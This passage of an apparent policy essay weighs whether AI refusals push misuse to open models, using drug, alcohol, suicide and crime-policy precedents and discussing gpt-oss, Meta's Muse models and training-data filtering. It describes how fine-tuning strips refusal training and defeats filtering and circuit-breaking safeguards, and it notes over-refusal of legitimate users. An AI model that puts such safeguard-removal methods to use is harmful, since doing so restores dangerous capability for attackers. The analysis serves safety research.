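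An unskilled person who loses access to Grok can therefore still get an image from someone else. That raises d, but the requester has to find the board, post the request publicly and hope a producer picks it.

Whether an image is public also affects r. Grok put the altered picture under the victim's post, where friends and strangers could see it. An image made privately may never reach the victim or anyone else, though it can do just as much damage if the maker shares it around a school.

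Kamachee and colleagues reject what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, that safeguards on new models are pointless once unsafe ones are public. They reason that measures that deter only some people still reduce harm. Grok is strong evidence for their view about casual users, but not about the committed producers on 4chan, who had capable open models before Grok's editor existed.

### How far the precedent applies to language models

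Image generators could run on a good gaming card. Cui and colleagues put the memory needed at 8 gigabytes for SDXL and 24 for Wan 2.1, while the largest open language models need data-centre chips. A person could stop using hosted image services and lose little that mattered for this kind of abuse. The same is true of language models for writing phishing messages, but not for finding unknown software flaws.

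Doing harm with a generated image also takes no further skill. A sexual picture of a real person hurts that person as soon as someone shares it, and a slightly less convincing one hurts nearly as much. Open image generators were already good enough to do this harm in their first year. Instructions for a weapon or a break-in do no harm until someone carries them out, and r for such tasks can stay close to zero until open models can handle every essential step.

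The lesson from Grok applies best to harms caused by large numbers of casual users, such as harassment. If a popular app makes it easy, thousands of people who would never set up a model themselves can each hurt someone they know. With biological weapons, nearly all the danger comes from a few determined people, and a fad on X doesn't show how those people would respond to a refusal.

The experience with customised image models applies only partly to language models. People have removed refusals from thousands of language models and shared the results, just as they shared image models of celebrities, and deleting one copy is equally ineffective. But an image model can learn a new face from a few photographs, whereas teaching a language model advanced virology or exploit writing takes expert material that is much harder to collect. An open language model is therefore less likely to overtake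 a restricted one in a dangerous speciality.

Providers can restrict hosted language models after launch, as X did when it restricted Grok's image editor for all X users 16 days after launching it, although the separate app lagged behind. Stability AI could not do this with Stable Diffusion 1.x, and people were still using its descendants on 4chan more than three years later.

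## Lessons from drug, alcohol and crime policy

Image generators provide only a few years of evidence about one technology, so both sides also cite older policies. Critics of restrictions point to Prohibition and the war on drugs, while supporters point to locks, as Gomes did when he defended chip controls. Researchers have studied several of these cases closely and found displacement ranging from almost complete to very little.

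### OxyContin and heroin

OxyContin is a prescription painkiller that releases the opioid oxycodone slowly over 12 hours. People who misused it could crush a pill and get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, replaced it with a version that turned gummy when crushed. The price didn't change, and patients who swallowed the pill as prescribed got the same pain relief.

Over the next four years, the rate of heroin deaths in the United States roughly quadrupled. To find when the trend changed, Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, fitted separate curves to the death rate before and after each month from 2009 to 2011. The clearest break came in September 2010, one month after the new pill arrived. Shipments of oxycodone stopped rising in the same quarter. None of the seven other opioids they checked showed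 a significant downturn then, so a general change in prescribing is an unlikely explanation.

Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared states instead of months. Before 2010, heroin deaths followed nearly the same path in states with high and low OxyContin misuse. Afterwards, deaths rose most where misuse had been highest, by 3.1 per 100,000 people for each percentage point by which the reformulated pill reduced misuse. Alpert and colleagues estimate that the reformulation could explain up to 80% of the rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. They also respond to the argument, made in one review, that other causes must matter more because heroin use was already rising before 2010. They accept that deaths had risen slightly since 2007, but reply that this doesn't explain the sharp break in 2010.

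Neither team could detect a fall in total deaths. Evans and colleagues describe the result as one heroin death for each opioid death prevented, but they found only that the combined rate showed no statistically significant change, which is a weaker claim. The result also varied by state. They sorted states into four groups by whether oxycodone shipments and heroin deaths had each been above or below the median before 2010. After the change, combined deaths grew more slowly in three of the groups, but not in the one where both had been high. So the new pill may have saved lives in places where heroin was hard to find.

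Most people who misused OxyContin did not switch to heroin. In a survey of people in treatment, which both teams cite, about a third said they had replaced OxyContin with other drugs, and 70% of that group had moved to heroin. Only 3% had stopped using drugs. The sample was small (153 people according to Alpert and colleagues, 244 according to Evans and colleagues), and people in treatment are likely to be the heaviest users. Among all recreational painkiller users, fewer than 1% said they had ever tried heroin.

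Even if only a minority switched to heroin, they could cancel the benefit because heroin is much deadlier. Evans and colleagues estimate that 0.5% of heroin users die of an overdose each year, compared with 0.15% of recreational painkiller users. By those averages, one person's move to heroin adds 0.35 percentage points of risk, more than the 0.30 points removed when two people quit. The averages probably exaggerate the effect, since the people who switched may already have been at unusually high risk.

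The longer-run results were worse. *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (Powell and Pacula, 2021) followed the states until 2017 and found that a state whose earlier OxyContin misuse was one standard deviation higher had 4.7 more overdose deaths per 100,000 people in 2017. First-time admissions to treatment for heroin had also risen, which suggests that the number of new addicts wasn't falling, though many people had expected the new pill to reduce it within a few years.

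Powell and Pacula argue that displaced users enlarged the illegal market, and dealers responded to the extra demand by mixing in fentanyl, a cheap and far stronger synthetic opioid. From 2013, deaths involving fentanyl and similar drugs rose fastest in the states most exposed to the new pill. Cocaine deaths also rose, mostly where the cocaine was mixed with synthetic opioids, so the harm may have reached people who had never used OxyContin.

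Heroin is the best precedent for the claim that displacement strengthens the developers of less-safeguarded models, because in both cases a substitute gains users and then changes. But heroin dealers collect money from every user, while someone who downloads an open model pays its developer nothing.

### Alcohol under Prohibition

The United States banned the sale of alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Because there are no reliable sales records for illegal alcohol, Miron and Zwiebel's *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* estimates consumption from deaths, mental health records and crime statistics. Consumption fell at first to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose to 60–70% within several years. Consumption was about the same just after the ban ended, and took roughly another decade to return to its pre-Prohibition level.

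Other estimates differ a good deal.

| Source | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clark Warburton (1932) | 1911–14 with 1927–30 | About 20% less alcohol bought |
| Miron and Zwiebel | Before the ban with its later years | 30–40% less alcohol drunk |
| VoxEU | 1910 with 1934 | 63% less alcohol per person |
| Miron | Effect of the ban itself | Modest, possibly an increase |

The 63% comes from VoxEU's *Legalise it*, which reports that drinking didn't recover until 1973. It measures apparent consumption, which statisticians normally calculate from recorded sales, so it would miss much of the illegal drink still on sale in 1934. The country was also in the Depression. Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, later came to doubt that the ban had much effect on drinking. He suggested that demand may not respond much to price, that the ban may have made drinking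 more attractive, or that illegal sellers may have kept prices down by avoiding taxes and regulations. But Blocker (2006), in *Did Prohibition Really Work?*, argues that the common view that Prohibition failed has little historical support.

Miron and Zwiebel inferred drinking partly from the harm it did, which affects how their numbers can be used in an argument about displacement. If illegal liquor was more dangerous, less drinking would have caused the same number of deaths, and the 60–70% would overstate how much people drank. That figure would then be closer to the share of harm that returned (d times r, in the break-even formula) than to the share of drinking that continued.

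Illegal liquor was probably more dangerous than legal liquor. The Cato Institute's *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure*, which is openly hostile to Prohibition, reports that deaths from poisoned liquor rose from 1,064 in 1920 to 4,154 in 1925. It also reports that the price of beer rose by more than 700% and the price of spirits by 270%. Beer was harder for smugglers and bootleggers to hide because it takes up far more room than whiskey with the same amount of alcohol, so drinkers moved to spirits. Opponents of drug laws call this pattern the "Iron Law of Prohibition", which holds that stricter enforcement makes the banned product stronger.

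Prohibition also added crime unrelated to drinking. The Cato Institute reports that the homicide rate in large American cities rose from 8.4 per 100,000 people in the 1910s to 10 in the 1920s. However, the rate had already risen from 5.6 in the decade before, a larger increase that the national ban can't have caused and that the Cato Institute attributes partly to earlier state bans.

### Britain's gas supply and suicide

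In the early 1960s British household gas contained carbon monoxide and was the most common means of suicide. Over the next decade or so the gas industry removed the carbon monoxide, first through new manufacturing methods and then by switching to natural gas. It did this mainly to save money, not to prevent suicides.

Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story. United Kingdom suicide rates, 1960-71*, compared suicides with the carbon monoxide content of domestic gas. As the carbon monoxide content fell, suicides by gas fell markedly in both sexes and every age group. People who cite this case as evidence against displacement often omit that suicides by other methods generally rose, and rose markedly in some groups.

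Not all of that increase was displacement. In *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, Kreitman and Platt found that suicides by other methods rose and fell with unemployment between 1955 and 1980, with a correlation of 0.88. Unemployment was rising in the 1960s, so some of those deaths would probably have occurred even if the gas had not been detoxified. Yet the total suicide rate fell from 1962 to 1971, contrary to what British experience would have predicted.

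Suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, according to *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988). Gas accounted for just over 40% of the 1963 deaths, or about 2,300, and for almost none by 1975. Since the total fell by about 2,000, only around an eighth of the gas deaths were replaced by deaths from other methods. This calculation is crude because many other things changed in those 12 years, but displacement would have to be several times larger to cancel the benefit.

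The usual explanation is that many people attempt suicide in a crisis that passes. Gas was in nearly every kitchen and needed no preparation, while other methods took more planning or were more frightening. Where another method was as easily available, more people seem to have switched. In the United States, gas companies made the same change in the 1950s, while car ownership was growing, and suicides by car exhaust then replaced gas suicides among men but not among women.

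### Crime prevention in particular places

Police and town planners often try to make crime harder in one place, with better locks, lighting, cameras or a changed street layout. An old objection is that offenders will simply move elsewhere. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of such projects, which contained 574 separate checks on whether crime had moved to another area, time, target, method or type of offence. Displacement appeared in 26% of the checks. In 27%, crime also fell beyond what the project targeted, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits, possibly because offenders don't know exactly how far the new measures extend.

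The 26% isn't a displacement rate. It counts how often researchers saw any displacement, however small, so it could coexist with large or trivial losses. For 13 of the studies Guerette and Bowers could also estimate the size, using a measure that Bowers had helped to develop. It needs crime counts from the project area (A), a surrounding ring (B) and a comparison area farther away (C), before and after the project:

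Displacement quotient = change in (B ÷ C) / change in (A ÷ C)

If burglaries fall from 100 to 60 in the project area and rise from 100 to 112 in the ring, while the comparison area stays at 100, the quotient is 0.12 / −0.40, or −0.3. This means 30% of the reduction has reappeared in the ring. A positive quotient would mean that the benefit had spread, and one below −1 would mean that the increase in the ring had exceeded the reduction. Without the minus sign, the quotient equals d times r. Where crime moved in these 13 studies, the increase nearby tended to be smaller than the reduction in the project area.

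Evaluators mostly look for displacement near the project, because they can count it there. They would miss a burglar who drives to another town or takes up fraud, so the finding is stronger for opportunistic offenders than for professionals.

It is unclear whether benefits could spread in the same way among AI services. Someone banned from one chatbot might assume that every other service is watching too and stop asking. But no one has measured this for AI, and anyone can try another model in a minute to see whether it refuses.

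### Banned communities that moved

Online forums are a closer comparison, since users can move with very little effort. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro et al., 2021) examines two communities that left Reddit, a large site of user-run forums, for their own websites after Reddit acted against them. r/The_Donald was for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels was a forum where men complained about their lack of sexual partners, often expressing hatred of women. The paper compares activity before and after each move and uses automated measures to track hostile language.

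Both communities had fewer posts, active users and newcomers on their new sites than on Reddit. The language on the site that replaced r/The_Donald showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation, but the other community showed no clear increase.

The drop in newcomers may matter most in the long run, because ordinary Reddit users could come across the old forums by accident, while the new sites mostly attracted people already looking for them. A refusal on a popular chatbot could have a similar effect if it keeps curious people from learning that a harmful technique is possible. The people who follow a banned community to a new site are its most committed members, so the average tone would become harsher even if nobody's behavior changed. Harm per remaining user can therefore rise while total harm falls.

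### Conditions that predict displacement

The cases differ in what people wanted, and in how easily they could get something similar.

| Case | Substitute | Effort of switching | How lasting the aim was | How much came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OxyContin | Heroin, cheaper and stronger | Low where dealers were common | Lasting, because of addiction | All of the harm at first, later more |
| Prohibition | Illegal alcohol, dearer and less safe | Moderate | Habit for many drinkers | About 30% of drinking at first, later 60–70% |
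| British gas | Other methods | High for many people | Often brief | Roughly an eighth of the deaths |
| Crime prevention | Other places or targets | Varied | Varied | Usually less than was prevented |
| Reddit communities | A dedicated website | Low | Lasting for a core of members | Fewer posts and members; one group more toxic |

Demand is strongest among people who depend on what they have lost. People addicted to opioids become ill without them, and few could just quit. AI misuse rarely involves comparable dependence, although a ransomware gang whose income depends on finding software flaws also has a strong reason to keep looking for another model. Someone attached to a companion chatbot may be more like a person addicted to opioids.

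The availability of heroin, a close and cheap substitute, had the clearest influence on the OxyContin results, since Evans and colleagues could compare states with similar oxycodone use but different amounts of heroin. Sellers had also made switching convenient. Evans and colleagues describe Mexican networks in which a customer phoned an operator and a driver delivered the drug. Heroin had also become pure enough for beginners to smoke or inhale it instead of injecting it. Hosted open models and ready-made uncensored apps similarly reduce the skill needed to leave a restricted AI service.

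How long an intention lasts may matter as much as how strong it is. A person in crisis can badly want to die and feel differently a day later, so delay protects them. It might also protect an angry teenager whose chatbot refuses to help humiliate a classmate. Delay does much less against a hacking unit that will have the same orders next month.

Displacement also grows as suppliers adapt. Bootleggers took several years to rebuild much of the alcohol trade, and fentanyl spread about three years after the new OxyContin was introduced. Alpert and colleagues describe how methamphetamine producers switched to unregulated ingredients when governments controlled others, so the controls affected prices only briefly. Early measurements of displacement after an AI restriction are therefore likely to underestimate its eventual size.

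The conditions sometimes conflict. Someone trying to make a biological weapon has a fixed aim but gets little practical skill from an open model, while an angry person who wants a fake nude image has a passing aim but a substitute that works almost perfectly.

### Harm reduction

Drug services often work on the principle that if people will do something dangerous anyway, it is better to supply a safer version and stay in contact with them than to drive them away. They hand out clean needles, prescribe methadone in place of heroin, and supervise people while they inject. Each visit is also a chance to offer treatment. Alpert told the American Economic Association that disrupting the supply of one drug may not be enough, and that treating demand, including with medication, may be more effective.

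For AI, the principle would favour these choices:

- Answer the safe part of a borderline request, which Zheng and colleagues found people resent far less than a flat refusal.
- Refuse the request but keep the account open.
- Give people with a legitimate need a supervised route, as verified access does for security teams, and make it quick enough that they don't give up.
- Avoid excluding whole countries where a narrower rule would do.
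- Make sure that people who leave anyway can find a safer open model, which is the argument for releasing one on purpose.

Powell and Pacula's results support part of this reasoning. Users switched from a pill of known strength to an uncontrolled illegal supply, and deaths rose. But the original, crushable OxyContin wasn't safe either. Deaths from prescription opioids nearly quadrupled between 1999 and 2010, while most people who wanted the pill could buy it. An unrestricted product can create new misusers as well as serve existing ones, and Grok's image editor seems to have done so within days.

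Harm reduction fits AI best when the person at risk is the user. Someone who asks a chatbot about a dangerous diet or mixing recreational drugs may be better off with a careful answer than with an anonymous forum. In these cases the developer and the user both benefit from a safer version.

### Where the analogies break down

Heroin users and public health agencies both have good reason to prefer clean needles, but someone planning an attack doesn't want a safer exploit, because an exploit that can't harm anyone is useless to him. The agencies can accept some continued drug use because most of the risk falls on the user, who is also their patient, but the victims of a cyberattack or a biological weapon haven't agreed to any risk.

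Physical goods also cost money to make and move. A heroin dealer has to buy, hide and deliver every dose, and police can raise the price by intercepting shipments. Copies of an open model cost almost nothing, so enforcement can't raise their price the way Prohibition raised the price of alcohol. The main physical constraint is the hardware that the strongest models need.

That hardware limit reverses the Iron Law. Bootleggers preferred whiskey because strong drink is compact and easy to hide, so drinkers got more alcohol per bottle. The AI models that are easiest to run privately are small and usually weaker, so a blocked user who switches to one may have to accept less capability. The Iron Law fits better when users switch to a large hosted open model, but then a company could monitor their use.

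Open models improve every few months, so the benefit of an AI restriction shrinks over time. The alternatives to gas in the 1960s did not improve that way, so the number of lives saved could keep growing for years. Fentanyl is the closest parallel to open models among these cases, but nobody could have predicted in 2010 when it would arrive, while developers can at least estimate when open models will catch up.

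Finally, the policies differ in whom they burden. Britain's switch to natural gas and the new OxyContin each removed a danger without affecting ordinary use. Households could cook just as well, and patients got the same pain relief. By contrast, most people whom an AI filter refuses had no harmful aim, and the filter denies them what they wanted. A researcher who used the OxyContin method to compare open-model use before and after a new filter could therefore find a sharp break in the trend caused mostly by legitimate users, such as chemists, novelists and security staff.

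## Releasing safety-tuned open models for refused users

The harm-reduction approach is to offer a safer alternative to people who will leave a restricted service. For AI, responsible developers could publish safety-tuned open models, which are open-weight models released with built-in safeguards or with dangerous knowledge left out of their training. A refused chemist or a security team with confidential logs then wouldn't have to rely on a model with weak safeguards.

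### Which users such a model could hold

How well this works depends on why people leave.

| Reason for moving | Would a safety-tuned open model meet the need? |
|---|---|
| Privacy | Yes, if the user has the hardware to run it |
| Lower cost | Yes, if it is as good for the price as its Chinese rivals |
| Fear of losing access | Yes, because nobody can withdraw a downloaded model |
| A mistaken refusal | Only if the open model refuses less than the hosted one |
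| Adult fiction | Only if its developer permits it |
| A harmful purpose | Often only after someone modifies it |

Most of the benefit is therefore a lower L, the burden that restrictions place on honest users. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that refusal training won't stop determined abusers, who can download a version someone else has modified. The safety organisation Concordia AI wrote the framework with Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models, so this admission comes partly from a company that releases open weights.

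Some companies also want an alternative because they won't use Chinese models, even on their own servers. In a 2025 Interconnects post, *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that these companies fear hidden flaws in the code the models write. He called his evidence hearsay, and he works on OLMo, an American open model that would gain from this reluctance. The House committee's finding that American companies widely use Chinese open models suggests the reluctance has since weakened or was never universal.

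### OpenAI's gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. It trained them to refuse dangerous requests but assumed that attackers would undo that training. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI modified the larger model to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make it (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They considered an attacker with expert staff and at least $1 million worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

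The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained it further in biology, with a web browser and specialist data, and in hacking, with 264 practice challenges. They compared the model mainly with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High" risk. In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

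In biology, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of unwritten laboratory know-how but scored lower than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. It roughly matched o3 on four tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, where it averaged 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with web browsing. The extra hacking practice hardly helped the modified model, which stayed below o3. No model in the comparison completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

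OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed this work and concluded that the modified model did not reach High risk in either field. OpenAI also assessed whether the release would advance open models' biological capabilities. On most of the tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues still thought the release might add a small amount of new biological capability.

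They probably overestimated that addition because they didn't give the rival open models the same kind of extra training. They could also have missed some risk because their training data was limited, their tools were simple, and they didn't try restoring the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training. OpenAI was also judging its own release.

Some of the results cast doubt on built-in safeguards. The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks, so its lack of skill, rather than refusals, limited its usefulness to attackers. New York University's ransomware prototype later showed that even the smaller gpt-oss model could write working malicious code. But because gpt-oss didn't refuse these tasks, it might also have helped a security analyst whom a hosted model had refused.

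For honest users, gpt-oss was a safer choice than the Chinese models of the time. In CAISI's 2025 tests, it was one of the American models that seldom complied with malicious requests that used jailbreaks. It also resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model, according to the Manhattan Institute's October 2026 policy paper *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*.

There is much less evidence of adoption. The paper cites Hugging Face's figures for February 2025 to February 2026, when Chinese open-weight models had 41% of downloads and American ones 36.5%. gpt-oss was available for about half of that period, and the national totals don't show how much of the American share it accounted for or how many people downloaded it because a closed model had refused them. Chinese models still grew on OpenRouter in 2026, although they might have grown faster without gpt-oss.

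### Meta's Muse Glimmer

Meta aimed Muse Glimmer, released on 10 August 2026, more directly at people who want to run a model privately. It has 30 billion parameters, and Meta trained it largely on the outputs of the larger Muse Spark. The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that it comes under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify it and build commercial products on it.

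Meta compressed Glimmer from more than 55 gigabytes to under 20, so it can run offline on a single high-end consumer graphics card. Digital Trends' *Meta's new AI model runs entirely offline* lists the Nvidia RTX 3090, 4090 and 5090 as suitable, along with Macs that have a Max chip. Glimmer therefore suits a clinic with a powerful workstation better than a teenager with an ordinary laptop. The most popular size of uncensored model needs much less memory.

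Meta said it had assessed Glimmer against its own safety framework for open-weight releases. It is unclear from that statement whether Meta tested the model by trying to adapt it for harmful use, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained at the launch that American developers face more restrictions on training data than foreign ones, and he opposed limiting access to foreign open models.

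Glimmer does better than Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 at planning and multi-step tasks but worse at operating a desktop computer, according to Digital Trends. A user choosing on quality alone could reasonably pick any of the three. Glimmer has no reliable public user count. Hugging Face can count its own downloads, but people can also get the model through programs such as Ollama and LM Studio, according to Business Today's *Meta unveils Muse Glimmer*.

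In October Meta followed with Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026) reports that Meta gave it extra safety training because users can modify open models, and that it passed release criteria drawn from Meta's scaling framework. It can run on two linked Apple desktop computers with up to a terabyte of combined memory, but most users will presumably use it through a host such as Fireworks or OpenRouter.

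### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, and a little further training can bring it out again. Developers could instead remove the relevant documents from the training data, so that the model never learns the material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch.

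Their filter worked in two stages. A simple program passed any document with fewer than two words from a list of terms such as "pathogen". About 92% of the documents passed. A small AI classifier then read the rest and separated worrying material from ordinary biology. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list caught.

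O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with public multiple-choice questions that serve as a harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and ran a harder version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, but matched the unfiltered model on general knowledge.

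The researchers then attacked the filtered models and compared them with models protected by circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal processing of a dangerous subject.

| Attack | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on the removed subject | Largely held | Failed much sooner |
| Further training on unrelated text | Held | Failed quickly |
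| Supplying the answer in the prompt | Failed | Held |
| Further training and supplying the answer | Failed | Failed |

The first attack trained the model on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text for 10,000 steps, which took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. That is more than ten times as much training as earlier protections had withstood. The second attack may matter more to honest users, because companies often adapt open models to their own documents and can accidentally remove a safeguard.

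O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not many, since someone who can run 100 could probably run thousands more. They think it is harder to get good training material. The documents and questions they used cost over $200,000 to create, and actually dangerous material would take more expertise to assemble. A state weapons programme could pay for that. A lone novice could not, but might benefit if anyone who succeeded shared the result.

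### What filtering cannot cover

A filtered model can still use information that the user supplies. The filtered models did well on questions they had otherwise failed when given a scientific paper containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking stopped this, until the researchers both supplied the paper and trained the model further. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone with a search tool could read the same paper without the model, which limits how much the model adds. A strong model might still explain a paper that the reader couldn't follow alone.

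Their models were also small and unable to compete with commercial ones, and the tests covered factual knowledge instead of laboratory work. OpenAI had a less encouraging result with a much larger model, gpt-oss. It cut some of the biology data in the model's training by about half, but gpt-oss scored about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model trained without that cut. The two results are compatible, because halving the material may leave plenty to learn from. They suggest that a developer's claim to have filtered its data means little unless it also reports how much it removed and what the model can still do.

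Filtering works best against precise knowledge found in relatively few documents. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text got mixed results, and their models were sometimes easier to manipulate afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can be abusive without specialised knowledge. If so, filtering would do little about harassment or fraudulent messages, which don't require rare facts.

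Hacking skill is also hard to remove because legitimate customers value the coding ability that helps attackers. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) uses coding as its example of this conflict between safety and usefulness. A developer can leave out rare virology papers and still sell a good general assistant, but a model that can't program would lose most of the customers who now use open models for software. Tencent's and Moonshot's reported cuts to offensive cyber skills suggest that developers can partly separate those skills from general programming. Nobody has shown how well such cuts would survive retraining, and a model that programs well probably needs less retraining to recover the lost skills.

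Work published in 2026 has not changed this picture much. Tse and colleagues call data filtering one of the most durable defences, and say that many protections added after training can be removed with modest effort. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats making open models resist harmful modification as an unsolved research problem. Developers have begun to use these methods in releases, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that researchers still struggle to measure how robust the safeguards are. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that any developer who publishes weights should take responsibility for building such safeguards, though it calls the methods early-stage.

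### Adding capability to the open pool

Anyone can modify a safety-tuned open model, so releasing a capable one could leave malicious users better off than before. The break-even formula gives a rough test. If a release raises the harm ratio by Δr, displaced users cause B × d × Δr in extra harm, and the release is worthwhile if L falls by more than that.

Suppose B is 100, half the blocked users move, and the release raises r from 0.6 to 0.65. The extra harm is 2.5, so if the new model also cuts L from 40 to 30, the release does much more good than harm. If the release instead raises r to 0.9, the extra harm is 15, which outweighs the same cut in L. This test is too generous to the release because it leaves out people who never used the restricted service but misuse the new model. It is also too generous if the new model draws people away from a monitored service, which would raise d.

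A model no better than existing open ones at dangerous tasks has a Δr near zero, and OpenAI made essentially this argument for releasing gpt-oss. But small increases can add up over a series of releases. If five developers in turn each publish a model 3% more capable than the last, each can correctly call its own contribution small, but together they raise capability by about 16%. Wallace and colleagues warned about this and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as the comparison with existing models. Tse and colleagues similarly want developers to periodically review how much risk successive releases have added.

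The safest release therefore improves on its rivals in ways that don't help attackers, such as a clearer licence, better support for small languages, lower memory use or stronger resistance to hijacking. Developers can also retrain a model that is already public. Microsoft and Perplexity did this with DeepSeek's R1 to reduce its political censorship, which added little or no dangerous capability. But Lambert reports that both versions became only slightly more willing to discuss American politics, and that Microsoft's refused more often than any other model in the DeepSeek group he compared.

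Tse and colleagues also suggest letting only approved users download a model. That would suit an incident responder who needs privacy and can pass vetting, but not a novelist who wants to stay anonymous. A single leak would make the model available to anyone, as in an ordinary open release.

### Stronger rivals and unpredictable releases

Refused users can also choose a competing model over a safety-tuned one. A security team usually wants the most capable model it can run, and a role-player may want the one with the fewest rules. When Hugging Face needed an open model in July 2026, gpt-oss was eleven months old, and the responders used GLM-5.2, which had come out the month before. A model released for refused users becomes less competitive as newer models come out, unless its developer replaces it.

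Developers haven't made replacements easy to predict. At Glimmer's launch in August, Zuckerberg promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 "soon". *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that three weeks later Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would open that model's weights. Muse Spark Open arrived in mid-October, days after Meta announced a stronger model that it kept closed. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. A company deciding in September whether to build on Meta's models could not have known when Meta would next release open weights, or for which model.

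The Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, calls these one-off releases a main reason developers choose Chinese models, and proposes a trade to fix this. The leading American developers want Congress to protect them from antitrust law so they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. Under the proposal, any developer that claimed this protection would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each one passed an independent risk evaluation.

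A release schedule would help companies plan, but it conflicts with the evaluation. If a model can fail the evaluation, customers can't be sure it will arrive on time, and if missing the date has serious consequences, the evaluators will come under pressure to pass the model. The schedule could instead promise a decision by a certain date, or a choice between a full model and a filtered one.

The paper also states that Chinese models "win today largely on price", which a release calendar wouldn't change directly. It argues that several companies could host the same American weights and compete on price, as they already do with Chinese ones. That is plausible, although a host's costs also depend on how much computing the model needs. Licences are another obstacle. Among models with more than 20 billion parameters, 81% of Chinese releases use one of two very permissive licences, compared with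 29% of American ones.

The antitrust protection could also let closed developers agree on a common set of refusals, and honest users who were refused could use the scheduled open models instead. Malicious users could download the same models, so the benefit would depend on strict independent evaluations of dangerous capabilities. According to the institute, the range of models strong enough to compete and safe enough to publish is narrow.

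### What adoption data would show

Total downloads would not show whether safety-tuned models had become the usual choice of refused users, because someone who downloads Glimmer to summarise emails may never have been refused. A study that followed the same people before and after the release would provide better evidence.

Suppose a closed, monitored service refuses harmless requests from 1,000 customers, and 200 of them take their requests to open models with weak safeguards. If a safety-tuned open model is then released, and 150 people choose it while 50 still choose the older open models, the release has moved three quarters of the 200 to the safety-tuned model. If 350 choose the new model and 200 still choose the older ones, the release has only drawn more people away from the monitored service. Counting only the new model's users would make the second result look better than the first.

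OpenRouter could make this comparison for hosted models, including Muse Spark Open, if its customers agreed. For models that people run themselves, researchers would need surveys or volunteers who share their usage. Both OpenRouter and the researchers should check whether people still use the model six months later, after stronger models have appeared.

Researchers should also compare downloads of the original model with downloads of versions that other people have modified to refuse less. If the modified versions were more popular, the release would mainly supply people who wanted no safeguards. Some of those people would be novelists or security analysts whom the original had refused too often, so many downloads of the modified versions would also give the developer a reason to check what its model refuses.
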